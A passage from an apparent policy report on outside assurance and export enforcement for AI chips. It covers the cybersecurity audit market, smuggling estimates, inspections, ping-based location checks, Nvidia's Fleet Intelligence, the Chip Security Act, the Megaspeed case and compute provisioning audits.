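CMMC shows how long it can take a government to replace companies' own assurances with outside assessments. Since the end of 2017, defense contractors that handle sensitive information had been promising to meet a list of 110 security requirements. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not consistently doing so. That year the department announced CMMC, which requires many of these contractors to get a certificate from an outside assessor every three years. The department then revised the program, had to build up a supply of assessors, and did not start putting the requirement into contracts until November 2025. BIS might face a similar delay if it decided to require data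 center audits.

### Insurers

Insurers began selling policies against hacking in the late 1990s. Breach-notification laws later gave them a clearer loss to insure, because a company could estimate the cost of writing to a million customers. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, insurers raised prices, and many refused to cover companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, put worldwide cyber-insurance premiums at about $15 billion in 2024.

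Insurers can therefore make their customers buy protection, but they often accept a signed questionnaire as proof instead of requiring an audit. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a policy it had sold to an electronics manufacturer. It alleged that the manufacturer had claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication but used it only for its firewall. Travelers discovered the alleged discrepancy only after an attack.

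### How much the world spends

Estimates of the industry's size depend heavily on what they include. A Gartner table that Zawya reproduces gives a 2023 total of $162.1 billion for security software, services and network security. Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024) gives $185 billion for the same year under the heading "information security and risk management". The $23 billion difference is as large as a typical year's growth.

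Gartner has also repeatedly raised its forecast for 2026 spending. In July 2025, it expected $240 billion (Gartner, 2025). Two months later, Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues (2025) raised this to $244 billion in *Forecast*. The figure was $246.2 billion by March 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $246.2B Security Forecast shows 10 categories growing 2x to 3x* (2026), and reached $247.5 billion in September.

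| Year | Spending | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Several hundred million dollars | Products sold only for security; a low estimate of the encryption market (National Research Council) |
| 2014 | $71.1 billion | Information security worldwide (Gartner, August 2014) |
| 2023 | $162.1 billion | Security software, services and network security (Zawya, from Gartner) |
| 2025 | $213.0 billion | The same three segments (Gartner) |
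| 2026 | $247.5 billion | The same three segments, forecast of September 2026 (Software Strategies Blog) |
| 2027 | $276.1 billion | The same, one year further ahead (Software Strategies Blog) |

Spending has roughly tripled since 2014, but the comparison is inexact because Gartner has changed its categories. The first row covers a much narrower market, so it can't support a growth rate.

Gartner's public summaries do not give a separate figure for audit and certification. Services account for $93.5 billion of the 2026 total, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast*. Gartner (2026) describes this segment as consulting, professional services and managed services, in which an outside firm runs a company's security. Audits probably fall under the first two. Working back from the 2027 figures puts those at about $61 billion combined. Most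 of that will be advice and installation, and some audit fees may be missing because companies pay them to their accountants.

British government figures do not settle how much of the cybersecurity industry is independent checking either. DSIT wrote in 2024 that Britain's assurance ecosystem for cyber security was worth nearly £4 billion to the economy, but that looks like a figure for the whole British cybersecurity industry. In 2021 the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had used the same "nearly £4 billion" for the industry and its 43,000 workers, calling the industry an example of a mature assurance ecosystem. Independent checking must be a smaller part, possibly much smaller.

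In its 2023 proposal for CMMC, the defense department expected more than 76,000 companies to need outside certification, at a cost of a little over $100,000 over three years for a small company. At that rate, certifying all of them would cost roughly $2.5 billion a year, or about 1% of worldwide security spending. That total includes the time of the contractors' own staff as well as the assessors' fees. So even a compulsory scheme covering tens of thousands of companies creates a market much smaller than the market for protection.

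### Why buyers cannot judge security

Customers cannot see whether a word processor's encryption works, as they can with its other features. The National Research Council found serious faults in foreign encryption products just by reading their brochures and manuals. One British product accepted a one-character key. American products were not reliably better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography got into files protected by four out of eight popular programs in less than two hours. A 1996 US government study quoted by Hoffman and colleagues found that customers sometimes chose foreign products over apparently weaker American ones because they could not measure the actual strength of either.

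In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what happens to a market when buyers cannot judge quality. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the argument to security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Suppose a strong product costs $300 a copy to make and is worth $400 to the buyer, while a weak one costs $100 to make and is worth $150. If half the products on sale are strong but buyers cannot tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $275. The maker of the strong product loses money at that price and leaves the market. Buyers then expect a weak product and pay no more than $150.

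An independent test can bring the strong product back if the test costs less than $100 a copy, the difference between what the product costs and what it is worth. A $500,000 test adds $50 to each copy if the maker sells 10,000 copies, but $500 if it sells 1,000. The tester must also be trustworthy, or the buyer will have the same problem judging the certificate as judging the product.

Anderson also looked at who suffers when security fails. When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks generally had to refund the money unless they could prove the customer wrong. British banks could more easily blame the customer, and Anderson argues that this made them careless and led to more fraud. Similarly, people will pay for software that protects their own computer but very little to stop it from attacking someone else's. Data center operators also have little incentive to prevent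 chip diversion, because it harms US security but costs them nothing until the government or a business partner punishes them.

### What made customers pay

Antivirus software and firewalls needed little more than a large number of customers who were losing money. Independent checking needed more help. The history suggests six conditions, though no product needed all of them:

- The buyer bears the loss. Breach-notification laws worked largely by moving some of the cost of a theft from the people in the database to the company that held it.
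- Someone the buyer cannot do without insists on it. This can be a government, but browser makers and card networks managed it without a law.
- There is a shared standard. Without one, a supplier with 200 customers might have to answer 200 different security questionnaires, and no single audit would satisfy them all.
- Someone accredits the assessors. This gives buyers a reason to believe a certificate from a firm they have never heard of, although accredited firms have also made bad mistakes.
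- Insurers ask for it. Their influence came late and has done more for sales of protection than for audits.
- There are very many buyers. Millions of shops take cards, so the card networks could spread the cost of writing a standard and training assessors very thinly. A scheme for a few hundred companies has to recover the same kind of cost from each of them in much larger fees, or find a government to pay.

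## How can an outsider verify where AI chips are?

An outsider can send inspectors to a data center to count and test the chips, or measure how long the chips take to answer messages from servers at known places. In October 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared these methods with several others and found only these two currently good enough for export enforcement. But an inspection shows only where the chips were on one day, and timing works only while the chips are switched on and connected to a network.

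Congress is close to passing a law that would require some kind of location check on exported AI chips. Nvidia has also announced that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free tracking software, which could reduce demand for companies that sell location checks.

### How many chips smugglers divert

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise. Nobody has counted these chips, so researchers have to estimate the total. The more than ten smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed give a minimum, to which researchers add an estimate of the smuggling that nobody noticed.

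Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures the AI chips diverted to China in H100-equivalents, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimate of the true total is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

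The range is so wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. If half goes undetected, the 300,000 known H100-equivalents imply a total of 600,000. If 90% does, they imply 3 million, far above the top of Epoch's range. Epoch's median implies that a little over half goes undetected.

Other evidence is narrower. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to document 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million, which probably contained hundreds of chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of Chinese models. In six models released since April 2026, it found patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow to be sold to China. This suggests the developers had access to Blackwells, but they could have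 used them remotely in another country.

Chips are easy to lose track of because they change hands often. Feldgoise explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that most of this happens outside the United States. Aarne and Grunewald (2026) report in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and does about 1,500 checks on end users a year across all the goods it controls. They think BIS does very few routine checks on AI chips.

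### Following the paperwork

The cheapest check is to choose some chips at random and follow their documents from the manufacturer to the data center. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checking whether the names, quantities and destinations agree across the export license, the invoice and purchase order, the carrier's tracking data, and the warehouse's record of what arrived.

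Certifiers already trace some farm and forest products this way. With chips, tracing tends to fail at the resellers. There are only a few large distributors but many small resellers around the world, and a US checker usually has no right to see a foreign reseller's records. People can also forge documents. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low and think it would mainly confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

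The other methods still require documents. An inspector who finds 4,000 chips in a building has learned little without a record of how many should be there. BIS knows how many chips an exporter has shipped to a customer over the years, but that total doesn't show what the customer has now. BIS requires a current inventory only from data centers it has approved in advance.

### Sending an inspector

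Before an on-site inspection, the company sends its export license, a list of serial numbers and a plan of the server racks. The inspector counts the servers, checks the serial numbers on a random sample and photographs them. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly effective, but it is expensive and intrusive.

Inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men connected with Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, and the inspectors saw non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

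The replicas would have failed a test that required them to run. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that equipment works, look for signs of tampering with labels, and check the identity of everyone who shows them around against a list the company sent in advance. A stronger test is to make a running chip sign a message with a key held in its hardware, because the key is much harder to copy than a label.

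### How many inspections would be enough?

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. They propose that private auditors accredited by BIS carry out the inspections and visit sites with more chips more often.

Suppose an inspector has the same chance, p, of visiting the chip's site each month. The chance of no visit in six months is (1 − p)⁶. To get 95% detection, that has to equal 5%:

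(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, so 1 − p = 0.607 and p ≈ 0.39.

The site where the chip is supposed to be therefore needs about a 39% chance of an inspection each month. This assumes that a visit always reveals the diversion. If each visit had only a 50% chance of revealing it, for example because of replicas, the chance of detection within six months would fall from 95% to about 73%.

The estimate also depends on chips being concentrated in large data centers. If all sites were the same size, 70 visits a month would give each a 39% chance of a visit only if there were about 178 sites, with roughly 5,600 chips each. If the same million chips were spread across 2,000 sites of 500 chips, the chance would be 3.5% in a month and about 19% over six months. Visiting large sites more often is a good way to protect the average chip, but smugglers could use small sites instead. Auditors would probably need to add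 some visits to small sites, especially new ones in places where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

Once on site, an inspector can test a random sample of servers, which is likely to reveal a large diversion but not a small one. Suppose a site has 5,600 chips, eight to a server, and the owner has replaced 70 of the 700 servers with replicas. An inspector who tests 20 servers at random has about an 88% chance of testing at least one replica. If the owner has replaced only one server, the chance is about 3%. Missing small diversions is acceptable if the aim is to stop anyone from assembling a large cluster in China.

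Aarne and Grunewald put the cost of visits at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That is just under $3,000 for each of 840 visits, which seems low when a visit may involve a flight, a day or more on site and a written report. They nevertheless call it an upper bound, because auditors would look for cheaper methods. Even if visits cost ten times as much, the total would be 0.05% of the purchase price. The cost is hardly a reason for a chip buyer to refuse visits, but $2.5 million a year would not support much of an industry.

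### Cameras and returned chips

Inspecting a data center by video saves the cost of travel. In one version, the data center installs fixed cameras that an outside auditor controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material between visits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each data center camera in view of another, so that the second camera records anyone who interferes with the first. In the other version, an employee carries a camera around the building and follows the auditor's instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just made up.

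The instructions have to be unpredictable, or someone could play a recording. AI has made this problem worse because it can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald rate both versions as medium, meaning they provide meaningful assurance but a sophisticated adversary could get around them.

BIS could also choose serial numbers at random and give the owner of each chip 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner who had already sold the chip to someone in China would have trouble getting it back in time.

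Data centers already remove chips from working servers when chips fail, so removing one for inspection need not be very disruptive. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare. But the embassy would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a fake, and BIS would need a central register of who owns which chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

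### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based verification puts a limit on how far away a chip can be, without anyone visiting it. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, runs the test:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has not used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends back the result. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
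3. The landmark measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, or 200 kilometers a millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the chip's distance d is at most the signal speed v times half the round-trip time t:

d ≤ v × t / 2

A reply that arrives after one millisecond therefore comes from a chip no more than 100 kilometers away.

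If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply from a chip in Johor after four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. A reply from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, would take at least 20 milliseconds because Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. The test therefore rules out China, but it doesn't show whether the chip is in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia. A cautious checker might use the speed of light in air, about 300,000 kilometers a second, which raises the limit to 600 kilometers and still rules out China.

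A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one is only a reason to look further. Cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If signing takes two milliseconds, it adds 200 kilometers to the maximum possible distance. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Hainan or from one in Johor with a bad connection. Using several landmarks helps, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance from each of them.

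Timing-based verification is less precise than satellite positioning (GPS), but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that it is harder to fake and precise enough for export controls. Engineers have already demonstrated a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100.

The method also cannot locate chips while they are in a box or a warehouse, because they cannot reply, and a smuggler might well divert them then. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices cover part of the journey, but only for shipments that officials already suspect.

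The result is also only as trustworthy as the keys, the landmarks and the network between them. An adversary with physical access to a chip might extract its key and use another machine to answer in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

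A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, in storage or in China. To tell which, the checker needs to know who is supposed to have it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that BIS require notice whenever a controlled AI chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. Those notices could supply the register needed for both return requests and pings.

IAPS estimates in its summary that setting up a software-only system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. But Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same paper, give under $1 million for developing the on-chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. The second estimate seems safer for planning, since somebody has to rent and protect the landmarks.

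### Which methods are good enough?

CSET's researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods include GPS, "inventory management tools" that track a company's chips, and methods that estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Feldgoise told Tavenner that all of these fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

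Avellar and Grunewald are more favorable to video and returned chips:

| Method | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Meets all four criteria (CSET) |
|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Low | Not among the methods compared |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes |
| Video, fixed or directed by an auditor | Medium | No |
| Returning chips on request | High | No |
| Inventory tools | Not rated | No |
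| GPS and network-based methods | Not rated | No |
| Ping-based verification | High | Yes |

Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET about video less than the table suggests. Both think a capable adversary could deceive the checker. CSET excludes video for that reason, while Avellar and Grunewald would still use it between inspections because it makes smuggling more expensive. The disagreement about returned chips is more serious. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner might send a replica or a different chip with a changed serial number, but they rely on trained staff to notice. Their ratings are their own judgments, and they did not test any of the methods.

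CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of on-site inspections and pings. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did in these simulations. The researchers therefore prefer pings for routine checks and inspections to follow up on suspicious results, although Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations too.

The IAPS figures make inspections and pings look closer. Inspecting a million chips would cost $2.5 million a year, as much as the cheapest landmark network. Inspecting ten million would cost $25 million, while the network might cost little more because one landmark can test many chips. Inspections should therefore be better for small numbers of chips and pings for large ones, but CSET found no scenario in which inspections were better. Presumably it assumed a higher inspection cost than Aarne and Grunewald did, which would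 be easy to justify because their figure is under $3,000 a visit.

A simulation also can't show how smugglers would respond. If they learned to keep diverted chips off the network, pings could detect far fewer of them per dollar. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much location checks would deter smuggling.

### Nvidia's free tool

Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia described it as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits. The company said it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, but gave no starting date. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

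Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is free and open source, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It shows customers where their chips are and how well they are working, and uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with the chips. More than 100,000 chips already use it, far fewer than the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's documented cases of smuggling.

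Fleet Intelligence clearly meets one of CSET's four criteria. It is repeatable, because software can report a location every day at almost no cost.

Fleet Intelligence's accuracy depends on how it determines a chip's location. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built an optional feature that could indicate which country a chip was in. Avellar and Grunewald say it times chips' replies to servers that Nvidia runs, and they expect it first on Blackwell chips. If neoclouds have to use this feature, Fleet Intelligence would be a form of ping-based verification and might satisfy CSET. If Fleet Intelligence mainly displays locations that customers have entered, it would be one of the inventory tools that CSET rejects.

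The main security concern is that customers install the software on their own machines. Publishing the code lets outsiders look for faults, but doesn't show that a particular customer is running the same code. The chip would also have to confirm which code is running, with a signature that the customer cannot forge.

Verifiability is the hardest criterion for Nvidia to meet on its own. It sells the chips, writes the software and, according to Avellar and Grunewald, runs the servers that time the replies. BIS would be relying on a company that profits when a sale goes ahead. A second party could fix this fairly cheaply by running some of the servers or by comparing a sample of Nvidia's results with inspectors' findings.

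The requirement also leaves out many buyers. It would apply to neoclouds such as Speedmatrix, but not to a university or a shell company that buys servers from a reseller. Kondi identified university purchases as one way restricted chips reach China.

Neoclouds may willingly accept Fleet Intelligence if it helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed the company's checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He said his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval. This is discouraging for a private firm that wants to sell location checks, because its customers will already have a free tool from their chip supplier. The firm would have to persuade them, or BIS, that an independent check is worth paying for.

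### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

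The bill lets the department choose the method. The department could require facility inspections, company statements or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That choice would largely determine whether the Act creates a market for assurance. Regular inspections would give outside auditors steady work. Pings would mostly create work for Nvidia and other chip makers, with perhaps a smaller role for whoever runs the landmarks. Company statements would create hardly any work for auditors, and they would not provide assurance unless someone tested them.

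Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when the inspector is coming can prepare. The department could still insist on unannounced visits, and would have to in order to get close to the detection rate that Aarne and Grunewald calculate.

The Act has support from both parties. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs it. So does Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation. GeoComply argues for the bill in *The Chip Security Act* (2026) and would probably benefit from it, because the company already advertises location checks to exporters.

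The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, publicly opposed the Act in March 2026. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that adding the Act to the annual defense bill has prevented proper debate. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), published in a New York University law journal, also criticizes the Act.

The annual defense bill is a promising route for the Chip Security Act because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it and two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Congress was expected to release the text within days. At a hearing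 the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. As of December 4, the Act was not yet law.

### Would tracking work, and would customers accept it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, the association's best-known member, had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", as Newsroom America reports. Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond when asked to confirm it. Its plans for Fleet Intelligence are better evidence, since a company is unlikely to announce a requirement it can't carry out. They show that tracking is practical for customers who cooperate, but not how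 well it would work against a determined smuggler.

Some data centers keep their machines off the internet for security, so pings from outside would not reach them. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that these operators could have on-site audits instead.

Foreign customers may worry about what else a tracking feature can do. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips would preserve global trust in American technology. Critics compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. The CAIS Action Fund answers that the government would get no live feed of chip locations. Companies would keep the data and notify officials only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

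The comparison with the Clipper Chip is unfair in one respect, because pings do not require access to customers' data. A chip can sign a random number without revealing anything about its work. But a customer in Jakarta or Riyadh can't easily confirm that the feature does nothing more, and any new code that answers outside messages could contain a flaw that attackers could use. Publishing the code and letting foreign experts examine it would help.

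In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained back doors. Nvidia denied that it did. Nvidia's location feature was still optional at the end of that year, but it will no longer be optional for neoclouds outside the United States once Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory for them.

Supporters reply that customers abroad could get more chips in exchange. If BIS could check where chips were, it would have less reason to restrict sales to whole countries. This is plausible, but the Act doesn't guarantee it. Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian company still needs a license for new chips even if it can prove where its existing ones are. Buyers would have a much stronger reason to pay for verification if BIS offered them faster approval in return.

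Even a perfect location check would miss much of what BIS wants to know. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American firm's cloud customers in the region or helping to train a model for a middleman with Chinese connections. Timing the chip's reply to a ping would not distinguish between the two uses.

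## How can an outsider verify who uses the chips, how much and for what?

An outsider can find out who is renting AI chips by tracing the customer's ownership. Comparing the data center's logs with its bills and electricity use shows how much computing the customer received. Finding out what the computing was for is much harder. An auditor can check whether the stated purpose fits the customer's business, but a front company can pass that test. The most ambitious method of examining the work itself exists only as a design.

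### Who is the customer?

Chip exporters already do some know-your-customer checks. According to Avellar and Grunewald, they typically collect a company's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, and sometimes compare these with a local business register. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to also collect the names of directors and major shareholders, the structure of parents and subsidiaries, the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company), the intended use and the address where the chips will run.

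The exporter then checks the names against government lists, including the Entity List, the Treasury Department's sanctions lists and a list of military end users. It also has to trace the shareholdings to the ultimate parent and find out where that parent is headquartered.

Searching the lists is not enough, as the case of Apex Enterprise Solutions, a company in Singapore, shows. BIS added Apex to the Entity List in November 2026, at the same time as Megaspeed, so a search a month earlier would not have found it there. Tracing its owners would have revealed the link to China, because Alibaba owns Apex.

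A company can hide a Chinese parent behind shell companies in places where the business register doesn't list shareholders. Commercial platforms such as SolidIntel, AEB and WireScreen automate much of the search for a company's owners, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a platform with incomplete or outdated records may miss those who hide behind complex structures. They think BIS may eventually have to accredit the platforms as well as the auditors.

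A check also describes the customer only as of the day the exporter does it. A data center's duty under the November 2026 rule continues after delivery, so a neocloud would have to repeat its checks regularly or pay someone to warn it when a customer's ownership changes.

### What Nvidia had to find out about Megaspeed

Megaspeed had no reported revenue when it applied to become an Nvidia customer about three years ago, and an apparent shell company had taken ownership of it days earlier. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told two House committees on December 2 that Nvidia's customer review "did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

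BIS guidance uses "red flags" for signs that goods may be going to the wrong buyer or use, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's needs, and an exporter who sees one has a duty to inquire. A lack of revenue proves little by itself, since a new neocloud has to buy chips before it can rent them out. Combined with a new owner that looked like a shell company, though, it should have led Nvidia to ask who controlled the owner, whose money would pay for the chips and who planned to rent them.

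The question about renters turned out to matter most. Reuters reviewed 110 entries from Megaspeed's internal contract records for 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that some of the largest involve Apex, including a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. The $13.3 billion total overstates the size of the business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Nvidia could not have found these contracts when it first reviewed Megaspeed, but a second review in the spring of 2025 might have found them.

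An auditor could have learned a lot by comparing the entries. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists a $547 million order by Speedmatrix for 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. Its Apex entries include a $445 million agreement for 2,248 "computing modules". The matching number suggests, but doesn't prove, that Speedmatrix bought those servers for Apex to use. The auditor's next step would be to ask for both contracts and the servers' login records.

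According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), Nvidia eventually stopped selling to Megaspeed and put it on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, the month after US investigators asked for records of Nvidia's direct and indirect sales to the company. Teter said he ordered this after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia into its Malaysian sites for compliance checks. Nvidia did not tell the US government about the decision.

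In July 2025, however, Speedmatrix recorded an $804 million order for 249 modules containing Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The seller was Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government had blacklisted in 2023. At more than $3 million each, the modules were probably full racks of 72 chips, or nearly 18,000 chips. Reuters could not establish whether Aivres delivered them. A no-sell list that only Nvidia can see won't stop a server maker from selling Nvidia's chips to a customer on the list. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

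None of this establishes that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The records don't show whether hardware arrived there, who ultimately used the computing or whether anyone obtained the necessary US licenses. Renting chips to Apex may well have been legal at the time, because earlier rules did not fully cover overseas cloud services. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). When the committees asked Teter whether he knew of any diversion by Megaspeed, he answered, "I don’t think I know that even today".

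Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could help show where the chips are, but it would be much weaker evidence of who used them in 2024. The law firm also owes its loyalty to Megaspeed, so BIS or a lender would want to see the underlying evidence as well as the firm's conclusion.

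### Auditing the customer checks

Someone outside Nvidia might have reached a different conclusion from the Megaspeed file. Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited auditors review exporters' customer checks, and that exporters upload a standard report on each large customer to a BIS website. The report would cover the customer's owners, sites and intended use, the results of the list searches, and any red flags and how the exporter resolved them. BIS has not set up either the website or the accreditation.

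Software would then compare the reports with BIS's license and shipment records to find customers that had received enough chips to need a report but had none. This check is probably the most valuable part of the proposal, because without it an exporter could avoid questions about a customer by leaving that customer out. It would work less well for chips resold abroad, since BIS may not have a record of every resale.

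Such an audit can confirm that the exporter asked the right questions, but not that the customer answered truthfully. The result also depends on what the auditor considers suspicious. Nvidia could have passed an audit in 2023 if the auditor had shared its relaxed view of a company without revenue. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want BIS to set clear triggers, such as a customer buying more than a certain number of chips in a year. They rate the effectiveness of both the checks and the audits as medium.

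### How much computing did the customer get?

A compute provisioning audit checks how much computing a cloud company has supplied to each customer. The cloud company starts with its logs of which chips it assigned to whom, its bills and, if it has them, measurements of how busy the chips were. For each customer it then calculates:

Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds × number of chips

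Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer's software achieves. It is always well below 100% in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and uses them at 40% of their peak speed. An H100 can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 30 days is 2,592,000 seconds:

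9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The cloud company knows the number of chips and seconds from its own records, but it often has to guess the utilization, because the customer runs its own software. The result moves in direct proportion to that guess:

| Utilization | Computing done by 1,000 H100s in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.51 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 30% | 0.77 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
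| 40% | 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 60% | 1.54 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

If BIS limited this customer to 10²⁴ FLOP, the customer would be over the limit at 40% utilization and under it at 38%. Few auditors could defend a measurement that precise. Avellar and Grunewald suggest estimating utilization from power use or assuming a default figure. With a default of 40%, a customer that achieved 55% would have done over a third more computing than the audit reported. But a default also converts the limit into chip-hours, in this case 720,000, which an auditor can check against the bills.

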